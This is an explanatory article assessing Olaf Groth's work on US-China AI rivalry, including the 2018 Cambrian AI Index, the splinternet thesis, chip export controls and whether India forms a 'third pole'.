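# Olaf Groth on US-China AI competition and the geopolitics of technology

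## Who is Olaf Groth, and what has he written about AI and world politics?

Olaf Groth is a German-American strategy adviser who writes about how states, above all the United States and China, compete over artificial intelligence (AI). He teaches strategy, foresight and policy at the Haas School of Business of the University of California, Berkeley. He also heads Cambrian Futures, an advisory firm in Berkeley, and is chief analyst of its newsletter, *GeoTech Radar*. "GeoTech" is his term for the overlap of geopolitics and technology, which Cambrian Futures' *Olaf J Groth, PhD* describes as "tech in geopolitics and global economics". The newsletter covers chips, energy, defence technology, regulation and supply chains, and Cambrian Futures' *Geotech Radar* page says it is for leaders who have to deal with all of these at once.

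Groth grew up in rural northwestern Germany and earned a doctorate in international relations at the Fletcher School of Tufts University. From 1997 he worked in industry, first for the telephone companies AirTouch and Vodafone, and later for Boeing in Berlin and the chip designer Qualcomm. He then spent four years at the consultancy Monitor Group. In 2011 he founded his own consultancy, which became Cambrian through his collaboration with Mark Nitzberg. Nitzberg, who brought the technical training, studied AI at MIT, led computer-vision projects for Microsoft and Amazon, and heads the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre. Groth has taught at Hult International Business School since 2012 and at Haas since 2019. He comments often on American and German television, and has also appeared on CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster.

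### The main texts

- In *Solomon's Code* (2018), Groth and Nitzberg survey how different societies approach AI and call for a "Digital Magna Carta" to define human freedoms; the paperback of 2021 bears the title *The AI Generation*.
- For the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Groth, Nitzberg and colleagues (2018) compared the AI policies of six countries in *Vergleich nationaler Strategien zur Förderung von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, the first of several studies.
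- Entsminger, Esposito and colleagues (2021), in *Imagining a global digital order*, an opinion article for the syndication service Project Syndicate, argued that the United States, China and the European Union export competing models of digital capitalism and need some common ground.
- Groth, Esposito and Tse, in *The Great Remobilization* (2023), offer leaders a method for planning amid five global upheavals, one of which is China.
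- Between 2024 and 2026 Groth gave a long run of interviews on chips, tariffs, Chinese AI models and the ambitions of smaller states, which his firm lists in Cambrian Futures' *Commentary on the most urgent emerging tech and geotech news*.

Groth wrote nearly all of this with others. The country study has five authors: Groth, Nitzberg, the business journalist Dan Zehr, and the analysts Tobias Straube and Toni Kaatz-Dubberke. The 2021 article has four: Josh Entsminger, Mark Esposito, Terence Tse and Groth, listed in that order. Project Syndicate's *Olaf Groth* page lists it as his only commentary there.

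*Solomon's Code* is the broadest of the texts. About a third of the book covers geopolitics, according to an unsigned blog summary, *Solomon's Code by Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg* (2019). Groth and Nitzberg call the United States and China "Cambrian countries", and Russia and Western Europe "castle countries". Their "digital barons" are very large American and Chinese internet companies that hold much of the world's data and capital, such as Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu.

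The second part of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's series extended the comparison to twelve countries, and the third, *Evaluation of the German AI Strategy*, examined Germany's own plans. In 2022 the foundation's American office published *The Emerging Global Data Economy*, another Cambrian report, by Groth, Straube and Moring, on data as an issue in international politics.

*The Great Remobilization* is more about leadership than China. Its "Five Cs" are COVID, the cognitive economy, cybersecurity, climate change and China. Its method is called FLP-IT, which stands for forces, logic, phenomena, impact and triage.

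### What kind of evidence this is

These are policy studies, trade books, opinion articles and broadcast comment. Groth has also published in management journals, including *California Management Review* and *Thunderbird International Business Review*, mostly on corporate strategy, innovation and entrepreneurship. Little of his work on AI and world politics has been peer-reviewed, so outside specialists had few chances to test the arguments before they reached the public.

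The country study is the best supported. It combines figures from sources such as the World Bank, the Top500 list of supercomputers and a ranking of computer-science departments into a score, the Cambrian AI Index. Readers can look up most of these figures, but not the patent shares, which came from a firm called M-Cam. According to the study, that source is not public. Even with perfect data, the index would show only where countries stood on chosen indicators at one moment. It cannot show that those indicators produce national power, and different weights might change the ranking.

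In *Benchmarking National AI Strategies* (2018), the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung reported that most of the indices and reports it examined had significant methodological weaknesses, and that the media had generally received them uncritically. This is a reason for caution with any AI ranking from those years, though it doesn't show that Cambrian's in particular was flawed.

The books rest on weaker evidence. The blogger who summarised *Solomon's Code* admired it but was surprised that a work of its quality had no index and only limited referencing. For *The Great Remobilization*, according to its catalogue description, Groth and colleagues drew on one hundred interviews and conversations with executives, policymakers, diplomats, generals and scholars. Such conversations are good evidence of how people in charge see the world, but much weaker evidence that those people are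 right, particularly about the future. The endorsements are not strong evidence either. *Professors Olaf Groth, Mark Esposito, and Terence Tse on 'The Great Remobilization'*, published by Hult International Business School, includes endorsements from the dean of Haas, where Groth teaches, and from Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, where Groth has been a member of the expert network.

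The 2021 article is short and cites no studies. Groth's broadcast comments are also brief, and they cover a wide range of subjects. In March and April 2024 he commented on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a possible TikTok ban, Boeing's change of leadership and layoffs at Tesla. A generalist's comments on the week's news can be shrewd, but they seldom include evidence that would let a viewer check them.

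Work of this kind can frame a question well and report accurately what governments had announced by a given date, but it cannot by itself establish causes or justify a forecast. Explanations and predictions by Groth and his co-authors need support from other people's research and from later events.

### Government posts and commissions

Groth has also advised three governments, according to *Olaf Groth*, a profile by the Abu Dhabi research institute ADIA Lab. He serves on the AI council of Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and on the advisory commission of Malaysia's AI office under Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim. He previously advised the prime minister's office of the United Arab Emirates.

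Groth's role in Kazakhstan is the best publicly documented. President Tokayev created the AI council by decree to advise on national AI strategy, as The Caspian Post reported in *President Tokayev Launches AI Council to Drive Kazakhstan's Tech-Fueled Future*. It first met on 1 October 2025. The president's office, in *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev held the first meeting of the Council* (2025), lists Groth among the speakers, with the investor Kai-Fu Lee, the computer scientist John Hopcroft and the Emirati minister for AI. ADIA Lab and Groth's own firm describe him as a council member, though the president's office does not expressly do so in its account of the meeting.

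A sponsored article in the San Mateo Daily Journal, *A World-Renowned Strategist, Olaf Groth, Maps How the Country Can Lead*, describes his speech. He urged Kazakhstan to link its AI centres to partners in Europe, the United States, the Gulf or China, and called Tokayev's plan for a digital society within three years "admirably bold". The article also promotes the Kazakh businessman Timur Turlov and cites a deal between Turlov's company and Amazon as an example of Groth's advice in practice. In August 2026 Groth, who advises Kazakhstan's president, also gave advice on the country's constitution, arguing that a single-chamber parliament would speed up decisions and make the country more competitive in technology.

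The German studies also had a sponsor with a purpose. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung is close to the Christian Democratic Union, which led the German government in 2018. That government was then drafting its first AI strategy, due for publication in early December. Gerhard Wahlers, the foundation's deputy secretary general, hoped in the preface to the English edition of *Comparison of National Strategies to Promote Artificial Intelligence* (Groth, Nitzberg and colleagues, 2019) that the comparison would "inspire the German debate". The federal government helped pay for the printing. The foundation added a note to the 2022 data report that the views in it were solely the author's.

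These ties are relevant when Groth recommends national strategies, because his firm sells strategy advice. Governments that come to see AI as a contest they must prepare for are potential clients. This does not show that any client altered a conclusion, and the 2018 study plainly describes European weaknesses, including the shortage of computing capacity and the gap between universities and business. The ties probably affect the starting assumptions more than the conclusions. A study that aims to influence a German strategy assumes that Germany needs one. Likewise, an adviser to Kazakhstan has a reason to stress how much room smaller states have to maneuver between Washington and Beijing.

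### Basic terms

The *splinternet* is the division of the global internet into separate national or regional systems with their own rules, infrastructure and information. Clyde Wayne Crews of the Cato Institute, a libertarian US think tank, coined the word in 2001 as a recommendation. According to Open Canada, he thought separate, competing networks would work better in the long run because users could choose among them. The word has since become a warning. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* uses it to mean a Chinese internet and an American one, with the rest of the world left to pick a side or steer between them. Entsminger and colleagues also use it as a warning, but they count the European Union as a third power with its own model.

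An *AI regime* is the set of laws, standards, institutions and values under which a country or bloc builds and uses AI. Countries that share an internet can have different AI regimes. For example, two states may let the same websites and data cross their borders but disagree about whether the police may use face recognition.

Groth and his co-authors call an economy that runs on AI, data and chips the *cognitive economy*. Hult's account of the book links the term to the theory that power and income shift towards whoever best manages "Human-to-Everything" relationships, meaning those between people and everything around them. The account includes no way to measure these relationships, so the term is more useful as a description of what modern economies depend on than as a theory that data could refute.

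*Compute* means the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI systems. In November 2026 the San Francisco station ABC7 quoted Groth on the theft of $11.4 million worth of chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors. *AI sovereignty* is a state's control over the data, compute and models it depends on. Groth argued for a version of it in Germany in the business daily *Handelsblatt* in August 2025, naming "compute sovereignty" and a working European data market among the conditions for the country's freedom of action.

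*Export controls* are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, here mainly American limits on selling advanced chips to China. They restrict access to computing power, since chips are physical goods that have to be shipped. *Digital Disintegration*, a scholarly article on AI governance, treats such controls as part of a wider turn to "techno-blocs", coalitions of states and firms that coordinate their control of key inputs and exclude outsiders. Chip controls do far less to restrict an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model moved American markets in early 2025, releases its models this way. Groth discussed DeepSeek on CBS that February.

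### Three recurring claims

In the country study, Groth, Nitzberg, Zehr, Straube and Kaatz-Dubberke argue that the rivalry between the United States and China depends on a combination of data, compute, research, skilled people, and companies able to turn results into products. Figures can support or contradict this claim, but those from 2018 are now dated.

In their book, Groth and Nitzberg add that differing values and rules divide the digital world into competing systems, as do Entsminger, Esposito, Tse and Groth in their article. This claim partly describes what had already happened when they wrote and is partly a forecast.

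Both works nevertheless recommend that the rivals agree on some common rules. Groth and Nitzberg propose a charter and a new body for global governance. The 2021 article proposes only a degree of *interoperability* (the ability of systems built under different rules to exchange data and work together) on shared problems such as pandemics and climate change. The value of such a recommendation, which no statistic can confirm, depends on whether governments with opposed interests would accept the rules and keep to them.

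## How does Groth compare the United States and China?

Groth's fullest comparison of the two countries is in Part 1 of a 2018 study that he and four co-authors wrote for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. They concluded that the United States led the world in AI while China was catching up. They attributed the American lead to influential research, more than 3,000 doctoral students a year, the largest number of AI startups, and forty years of growing cooperation between universities, public authorities and business. Seven of the world's ten biggest technology companies were American. China had more internet users, a protected home market and a government prepared to spend heavily. The city of Tianjin alone announced a 12.8 billion euro fund for the AI industry and higher education.

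The two governments also approached AI differently. The Obama administration had published a national strategy in 2016, but by mid-2018 the Trump administration had not written one. It mainly wanted to fund early-stage research and remove rules that held companies back. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan in July 2017 and provided for a new office to carry it out. Groth and his co-authors thought China had the advantage in putting AI to military use because its companies worked closely with the armed forces, while the Pentagon often met resistance in Silicon Valley.

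### How the Cambrian AI Index works

The Cambrian AI Index puts the comparison into a single number per country. It has three groups of indicators:

- general requirements, such as data, computing power and students
- research and development
- commercialisation, which includes patents, startups and robots

Because the results of AI were hard to measure directly in 2018, the authors used proxies. For example, they used the number of internet users in a country as a proxy for the amount of data it produces.

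The United States scores 1 on each proxy, and every other country's score is relative to that. For example, China had 11 AI research institutes and the United States had 126, so China scores about 0.09 on that proxy. The authors then average the proxies within each component (such as computing power), the components within each group, and finally the three groups. They apply no weights because good weights would need empirical studies that did not exist.

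Averaging in stages still gives the proxies different weights. Patents are one of four components of commercialisation and have only one proxy, so that figure makes up a twelfth of the whole index. The number of supercomputers is one of five proxies for computing power, which is itself one of four components, so it makes up only a sixtieth. The patent figure therefore counts five times as much, simply because the index has more proxies for computing power than for patents.

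The scale is also a problem. According to the methodology chapter, it runs from 0 to 1, which, taken literally, gives China no extra credit for having three times as many internet users as the United States. However, the axis of the published chart goes up to 1.2. The authors published the scores only as bars in that chart, without numbers.

The table gives some of the underlying data, which date from 2016 to 2018.

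| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users | 246 million | 730 million |
| Supercomputers in the world's top 500 | 124 | 208 |
| AI startups | about 1,400 | 383 |
| Institutes with active AI research | 126 | 11 |

Most of these comparisons look different when a second measure is included. China had more of the top 500 supercomputers, but the United States had six of the top ten and China two. A list of the 100 most influential startups included 77 American companies and eight Chinese ones, yet in 2017 Chinese startups attracted 48 percent of the world's equity financing for AI startups, against 38 percent for American ones. China ranked last of the six countries for the availability and quality of public data, scoring 19.64 out of 100, but Groth and his co-authors thought the enormous data pools of Chinese technology companies made up for this.

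The figure of 11 institutes is the least reliable. It comes from CSRankings, which ranks computer-science departments by their publications at selected conferences, and the authors mention that the McKinsey Global Institute had counted 30. CSRankings is also the source for four of the index's proxies: institutes, active researchers, doctoral students and master's graduates. The authors estimated the last two by multiplying the number of researchers by four for doctoral students and by seven for master's graduates, factors that Nitzberg took from a sample of leading American laboratories. (China's doctoral figure doesn't match this method: four times 271 researchers is 1,084, but the study has 800.) If CSRankings missed Chinese researchers, China's score would be too low on several proxies.

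### Patents: one country, two very different scores

The choice of proxy matters most for patents. China published about eight times as many patents with "deep learning" in the title or abstract as the United States did. But in their chapter on China, Groth and colleagues report that between 2015 and 2017 an average of 1.3 percent of Chinese AI patents had an international equivalent, a matching patent that the owner can enforce abroad, compared with 74 percent of American ones.

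The chapter on the United States uses the 74 percent differently, as the American share of the world's internationally enforceable AI patents. This reading fits the methodology chapter, which defines the proxy as each country's percentage of such patents, and the figure of about 3 percent for South Korea. So 1.3 percent is probably China's share of the world total, and the sentence in the China chapter is probably a mistake. Under either reading, China had few AI patents that it could enforce abroad.

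With the United States set at 1, China scores about 8 on the keyword count and about 0.02 on the proxy that the index uses. The two counts aren't perfectly comparable, since the first covers only deep learning and the second covers AI more widely, but they differ by a factor of several hundred. Even with scores capped at 1, replacing the index's proxy with the keyword count would raise China's overall index by about 0.08.

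Neither count is obviously the right one. A patent that is valid only in China still protects an invention in one of the world's largest markets. But a large number of patents may contain few important inventions, and the authors acknowledge that patent counts don't measure quality. They used internationally enforceable patents because that was accepted practice. In a note they add that readers with a strategic interest should follow China's domestic figures closely, "in order to be prepared for potential competition among regimes". The caveat is sensible, but it is a significant concession, because the index would have left out the more important number if Chinese patent rules gained influence abroad.

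### Does the 2018 criticism of AI indices apply?

Stefan Heumann and Nicolas Zahn did not examine the Cambrian AI Index in their Stiftung Neue Verantwortung report on AI benchmarks, which lists eleven other indices and reports. Their criticism does apply to one of the index's sources, a count of AI startups by the investment firm Asgard and the consultancy Roland Berger.

Heumann and Zahn objected that this count had no definition of a startup. DeepMind, which Google had bought for around 580 million euros, counted the same as Bunch, a Berlin company with fewer than ten employees. They also asked how the compilers had overcome the language barrier in looking for Chinese startups. If the compilers hadn't, the figure of 383 is too low. These flaws have little effect on the index, though, because the startup count determines only one forty-eighth of it, and the list of the 100 most influential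 startups partly corrects for differences in quality.

Two of Heumann and Zahn's more general complaints also apply to the Cambrian index. They criticised definitions of AI that rest on a comparison with human intelligence, and Groth and his co-authors define it broadly as the ability of machines to learn, think, plan and perceive. They also pointed out that an index built from other indices has the flaws of those indices, and the Cambrian index includes two, the Network Readiness Index and the Open Data Barometer. Heumann and Zahn found that most index makers barely described their methods, but Groth and his co-authors list every proxy across eight pages, with its source and a reason for including it.

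### China's targets and weak points

China was the only one of the six countries to set measurable economic targets for AI. Groth and colleagues summarise them as follows:

- **2020:** catch up with the leading countries, with an AI industry worth 19 billion euros and related industries worth 126 billion
- **2025:** become the world leader, with 51 billion and 635 billion euros
- **2030:** achieve supremacy, with 130 billion and 1.2 trillion euros

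Stiftung Neue Verantwortung describes the 2025 target more modestly, as research breakthroughs and world leadership in certain technologies. China has missed the target as Groth and his co-authors describe it, because the strongest publicly available models in December 2026 come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, which might be enough to meet the more modest version.

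Groth and his co-authors are skeptical of the plan. They quote another group of analysts who called it a "wish list for Santa Claus", and they identify three weaknesses.

The first was basic research. In 2017 Chinese researchers published 11,383 citable papers on AI, more than researchers in any other country, but American and British papers had more influence. The authors concluded from this that Chinese work contained less scientific innovation. Companies paid for more than three-quarters of Chinese research and tended to want applications, and universities had depended more on outside money since the 1980s. The plan promised funds for basic research, but a government cannot decide when breakthroughs will happen, and good conditions for research take time to develop.

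China was also short of talent. The government's Thousand Talents programme, which began in 2008, offered money and less bureaucracy to Chinese scientists who returned from abroad. Many returned, though not the "best of the best". Researchers with American doctorates rarely came back, or came only for a while, because they cared more about working conditions than about money. Alibaba, SenseTime and other Chinese companies responded by opening large laboratories in the United States.

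China depended on foreign chips, which became clear in 2015 when the American government blocked some sales. China's national government had a 15 billion euro investment fund for the semiconductor industry, and companies planned ten new plants for 2016 and 2017.

The study also warns that the United States could lose its lead in AI by turning away the foreign researchers that lead depends on. Sara Sabour, an Iranian researcher at Google, could not get an American visa and moved to Toronto to work with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

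### Is it a "race" or a "cold war"?

The study's summary opens with the statement that "the race for world leadership" in AI has begun. The index reflects much the same view, since it measures every country by its distance from the United States. Groth's next public comments were partly about whether this language was right. Cambrian Futures lists a talk at the Samsung Forum on 24 January 2019 whose title includes "the question if there is an AI race". It also lists an assessment of the rivalry by Groth and Nitzberg, dated 21 March 2019, under the headline "Technology in midst of 'Cold War 2.0' between America and China".

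The phrase was already common. In January 2019, *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, a report from the Washington think tank Brookings, described "near-daily invocations of the Cold War" and frequent comparisons with an arms race. In July 2026, the Emirati newspaper The National (2026) wrote that the prospect of a cold war was about the only point of agreement in most discussions of the AI boom.

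Specialists agree much less. Some scholars of international relations expect serious conflict whatever the technology. The best-known is Graham Allison, whose "Thucydides trap" is the theory that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace a dominant one. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a literature review, traces the cold-war idea mainly to the "securitisation" of AI, in which officials and commentators treat AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses. Critics cited in the review object that the cold-war idea exaggerates China's abilities and serves the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors.

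Some evidence supports the point about commercial interests. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that America "must win the AI war". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with this as an example of how AI companies promoted the idea of an AI race. A commercial motive doesn't make a claim false, and China did publish a plan to overtake everyone else by 2030. The charge of exaggeration has also become harder to defend as Chinese models have improved.

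A better objection is that the competition has more than two sides. According to the Hertie School's *Is there an AI cold war?*, Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova accept that some of the security concerns are genuine but find too little evidence for a contest strictly between the United States and China. Groth has since moved closer to this view. In March 2026 the legal news service MLex quoted him in an article on AI's emerging "Cold War". In the quotation, as reproduced by Cambrian Futures, he describes India, with the Global South behind it, as "a clear third pole in the global AI economy". If he is right about India, "Cold War 2.0" is now a poor description, and may always have been.

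### How the 2018 judgements look in 2026

The general judgement that China was catching up has held. According to The National, DeepSeek's model, which Groth discussed on CBS in February 2025, rivalled those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI impressed and alarmed American technology circles with its open model Kimi K3. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, so The National went slightly too far when it concluded that China seemed to have caught up in model performance. But the gap is much smaller than a reader of the 2018 study would have expected from 11 institutes against 126.

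Chinese companies built models close to the best in the world within a decade, even though Groth and his co-authors may well have been right that Chinese papers had less influence in 2017. This counts against the weight they gave to basic research. Companies can read published research from anywhere, so a country may do well at building AI without leading in the science behind it. The number of internet users has also become a poor measure of a country's strength in AI. Developers train large language models mostly on text, much of it public, and a developer in a small country can collect that as well as one in China.

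The evidence on talent is thinner. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that research partnerships between the United States and China were still the most numerous in the world, more than twice as many as for the next pair of countries. It also described two centres of science that had grown more separate since 2016, with limits on the movement of researchers and fewer exchanges. Such limits could hurt both countries, since China loses access to American training and the United States loses recruits. The study's warning about immigration therefore seems well judged. Figures on partnerships cannot show whether the best Chinese researchers now go home.

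The warning about chips has held up best. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and hardware is still "the clearest U.S. advantage" according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, which compares the two countries on seven dimensions. One mistake in the index was including revenue from FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture. They were included because Intel and Microsoft expected them to dominate AI hardware, but Nvidia's graphics processors became the standard.

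People disagree much more about whether export controls work. Supporters can argue that advanced models need enormous numbers of chips, so a country with fewer chips will train fewer and smaller models and serve fewer customers. On this view, the controls are one reason American companies are still ahead.

Opponents of the controls point out that Chinese companies have kept producing better models under them. The full title of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* includes the phrase "Chip Bans Aren't Working." Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips. According to UTS, Huawei's AI chip is comparable to the leading American products and appeals to countries that cannot buy Western technology. In its introduction to *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan University scholar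 Cai Cuihong, the Chinese news site Guancha.cn presents almost a decade of American pressure as a campaign against Chinese high technology that has ended in near panic in Washington.

The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on what Chinese companies would have done with as many chips as they wanted. Kimi K3 shows that the controls haven't stopped China, but they may still have slowed it down. Both sides could also be right over different periods, if the controls hold China back for some years while encouraging it to build an industry that no longer needs American chips.

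Groth's latest comments on chips are relevant to this dispute, though he was discussing the theft of $11.4 million in Nvidia hardware. In August 2026 a truck collected six pallets of it in Oakland and never reached Texas. Groth called such chips "a national security asset" and said they sell abroad for about double the American price, according to ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026). His example of $550,000 for a chip sounds more like the price of a whole server. He also said the stolen chips could be going to China, but this was speculation, since police had made no arrests and did not know where the cargo was.

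If he is right about the price difference, it gives some support to both arguments. Buyers don't pay double for something they can easily get, so the controls may well be making chips scarce in China. But the high price also makes smuggling them in more profitable.

None of the proxies in the 2018 index measures a country's power supply, although chips need electricity to run. JPMorganChase treats power as a separate dimension and calls it "China's expanding edge". Groth discussed the subject later, in a July 2024 CBS interview about the strain AI was putting on the American power grid.

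## Why does he expect AI and digital systems to split apart?

The fullest version of the argument is in a December 2021 Project Syndicate article by Entsminger and colleagues. They start from the premise that the digital economy has no common order. The United States, China and the European Union have each spent years developing their own model of digital capitalism, and each increasingly exports it to developing and emerging economies. Many of those countries are still deciding how to expand and govern their digital systems. If they adopt rival models, the differences between the three powers spread to the rest of the world, and the internet becomes a splinternet.

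The authors say little about what each model consists of, but they mention what the three governments were doing at the time. President Biden had put critics of the technology industry in charge of bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission. China had introduced a law on personal information and was running a large antitrust campaign against its own internet companies. The EU was building on its data protection law, the GDPR, with further rules for digital markets and AI. The authors see possible common ground in these efforts to restrain powerful platforms, but they think rival visions of the internet's basic structure had already "put down deep roots".

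### The evidence for a splinternet

One of their examples is satellite navigation. China has BeiDou, Europe has Galileo and India has a regional system, so none of them has to rely on the American GPS. This does divide control, but the systems are still compatible. Most smartphones use several of them at once and work better as a result. India's system also doesn't fit well with a theory of three digital powers.

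Another example is isolated information. People in separate silos, the authors write, have fundamentally different views about facts. A government can cause this by blocking foreign websites, as China does, but algorithms can also cause it within one country. In a 2019 interview on the Tufts Now podcast *Tell Me More*, Groth worried about software that sorts people into "opposite camps" and feeds each camp different news. This sorting is a serious problem, but it would exist even if the internet were fully unified.

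The authors also point to the falling cost of surveillance and propaganda. Platforms like Facebook had in effect subsidised disinformation campaigns, and a government could now build a system of social control by "assembling the right apps". This explains why illiberal government might spread, but it is weak evidence of a technical split, because tools that any government can buy and combine have already crossed borders.

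### The two harms

One harm Groth and his co-authors expect is unequal access to technology for shared problems. Climate change and pandemics affect liberal and illiberal countries alike, but they expect only some countries to get the tools for adapting to a warmer climate or tracking an epidemic.

The other harm is incompatibility between digital economies. The authors want governments to address both harms together, because a programme that widens access but ignores a country's own plans for growth could lock the country into a digital economy it would not have chosen. For instance, a foreign power might supply a health-data system that works well in an epidemic but leaves the country dependent on that power's cloud companies for decades.

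The second harm follows from the argument more clearly than the first. Poor countries often get new technology late because it is expensive, and that would be true whether there were one internet or three. A split could lengthen the delay by duplicating effort or making help conditional on political loyalty, but the article includes no evidence of how much.

### The part played by values

In *Solomon's Code*, Groth and Nitzberg attribute the differences between the models partly to values. According to the blog summary *Solomon's Code by Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg*, they trace Chinese attitudes to Taoist, Confucian and Communist thought, and Japanese attitudes to the strains of an ageing population. Both countries therefore differ from the West over privacy and how people should relate to machines. Groth and Nitzberg expect philosophies of regulation to conflict, "as they should", mainly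 over values, trust and power.

Groth's TEDx talk from the same period complicates this, because its abstract refers to the "dynamically evolving values" of people and societies (Groth, 2018, *TEDX TALK*). BusinessBecause's *Hult Reviews The Future Of Artificial Intelligence With TEDx Talks* quotes him as saying that people have dormant and emerging values and make trade-offs between them every day. A society works out its own hierarchy of values through politics, and that hierarchy can conflict with an individual's. If that is right, a country's policy does not simply follow from its culture, because people within the country disagree about what matters and some of them get their way.

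In December 2024 Groth and the Indonesian entrepreneur Gita Wirjawan discussed the US-China rivalry in a podcast called *Techno-Confucianism: Is a New Cold War Happening?* The title alone is poor evidence that Groth thinks Confucianism drives Chinese AI policy. The published description does not define "Techno-Confucianism", and most of the chapters listed are about other things, including "the bifurcation of AI development", digital decoupling between the United States and China, energy and India.

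The label does refer to something real. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Bell (2026) describes a political system that is officially Marxist but increasingly seeks legitimacy in the Confucian tradition. In *China's Civilizational AI Project*, Laruelle describes a more ambitious claim, that Confucian, Daoist and Marxist ideas can form a single governing doctrine. But both accounts are about how China's rulers justify what they do, and a government can use an old tradition to justify a policy it adopted for different reasons.

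### Where cultural labels help, and where they don't

The 2018 country study is a good test because Groth and colleagues compared how the US, Chinese and European governments dealt with the ethics of AI.

In Washington, the Obama administration's strategy included requirements for more transparency when AI supports a decision. It also suggested two layers of monitoring, one for how a system operates and one for its ethical and legal effects. The documents from the Trump administration's AI summit in May 2018 had none of this, and mentioned only possible harm to workers. (Senior officials told the authors privately that ethics was still an important consideration.)

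China put economics ahead of ethics. It planned to phase in AI laws and ethical standards from 2020, with all of them in force by 2030. Groth and his co-authors thought the planned social credit system, which rates citizens' trustworthiness, served more to control society than to protect data. Even so, Chinese experts were discussing "moral machines" and stronger controls.

European governments cared most about ethics, and Groth and colleagues considered this a strategic strength. They also complained that Europeans had produced hardly any concrete proposals, and argued that Europe would spread its ethics more easily with more digital economic power.

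Culture explains the European case best. The EU has made human rights and data protection a guiding theme of its technology policy and has accepted commercial costs to do so. Culture explains the American case badly, because the country changed presidents between 2016 and 2018 without changing its values. China's policies have also changed too much for a 2,500-year-old philosophy to explain them. The government gave universities more autonomy starting in the 1980s, but by 2018 it was using party committees to increase its influence over technology companies.

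Labels can also hide similarities between the two countries. In the 2019 podcast, Groth said that Chinese authorities had stopped people with low social credit scores from buying millions of train and plane tickets. He then listed American examples: face recognition for sheriffs in California, algorithms that help courts set bail, and software that predicts crime in New York. He did not treat the two countries as equivalent, because their intentions and the extent of their monitoring differ. Still, the comparison suggests that laws and courts may explain more of the difference than philosophy does, since an American defendant can at least challenge a bail decision before a judge.

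### "AI superpowers" and "fortress countries"

The country study also divides countries by economic structure. Its "AI superpowers" are the United States and China, where young companies and global internet firms largely determine what happens in AI. Its "fortress countries" are those of continental Europe, which concentrate on science and on protecting the individual but have no internet companies of that size. Groth and colleagues partly blame deep public scepticism towards digital technology, which makes policy defensive. European governments paid for research networks, open data and help for established manufacturers. Groth and colleagues also call European science and European business "fortresses", and thought the two had too little contact with each other.

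This contrast explains more than the cultural one. The United States was deregulating while China was tightening state control over its technology companies, but both had firms that sold to enormous markets. Groth and colleagues expected neither trend to slow the worldwide distribution of the two countries' AI products.

### How many blocs?

Groth has changed his count of the powers several times. In *Solomon's Code*, he and Nitzberg grouped India with Nigeria, Indonesia and Barbados as "Improv Artists", countries that were developing particular aspects of AI.

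In October 2019 Groth and Tobias Straube wrote an article for the German news site Zeit Online about Europe's position between the United States and China. According to Cambrian Futures' summary, the article argues that the conflict forces other countries to choose a side and that Europe lacks a competitive model of its own. This was already a common worry in Germany. Four months earlier *5G and the US–China Tech Rivalry* (2019), from the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, had described Europe as put on the defensive by the dispute over the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

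In *Analyse aktueller globaler Entwicklungen im Bereich KI mit einem Fokus auf Europa*, a January 2021 study for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Groth and Straube argued that Europe's research, market and ethical principles would not be enough for it to hold its own beside the United States and China. They thought other countries would have to move at least partly towards the American or the Chinese view, and that Europe's approach fitted best with the liberal ideas of the US constitution. Yet the Project Syndicate article of December 2021 described the EU as one of three digital powers.

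These two positions are compatible if the count of three powers refers to regulation and the count of two refers to technology. Companies far outside the EU follow its rules, and Groth and Straube call the GDPR a worldwide standard, but the EU produces little of the technology that those rules govern.

By June 2023 Groth was describing a "G2+X world". In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, he predicted that the United States and China would lead together, "maybe followed by India or potentially Europe". Second-tier economies such as Brazil and Turkey would switch sides from one issue to the next. This is a considerable retreat from the idea that every country must choose a side, and it probably describes more accurately how such countries behave.

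In March 2026, he told MLex that he favoured India as the "X". He said India could surpass Europe because it can use its data to build up computing power and spread AI across the Global South (remarks reproduced in Cambrian Futures' *Olaf was quoted in MLex on AI's emerging "Cold War"*). He was probably responding to the India AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi that February. In *AI's new Cold War*, the MLex article published the week of his comment, Patel, Whitford and colleagues (2026) describe a new trans-Pacific technology bloc and suggest that the summit may have begun to narrow the global divide.

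India has enough internet users to be considered a possible third pole, but it looks much weaker by other measures, and user numbers have turned out to be a poor guide to strength in AI. Groth and Straube put India's internet users in 2019 at 560 million, compared with 854 million in China and 397 million in the EU. ORF Middle East reports that the United States took $285.9 billion of the world's $344.7 billion in private AI investment, or about 83 percent. It treats China as the second pool of capital and the Gulf as the emerging third. Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) points out that middle powers seeking more autonomy in AI lack control over the supply of chips.

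American companies are also expanding in India. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and OpenAI opened one in Mumbai around the time of the summit. India may well become one of the places where most people use AI, which would give its government bargaining power. But that would not make India a separate producer of AI on the scale of the United States or China, so calling it a "third pole" is a forecast for now.

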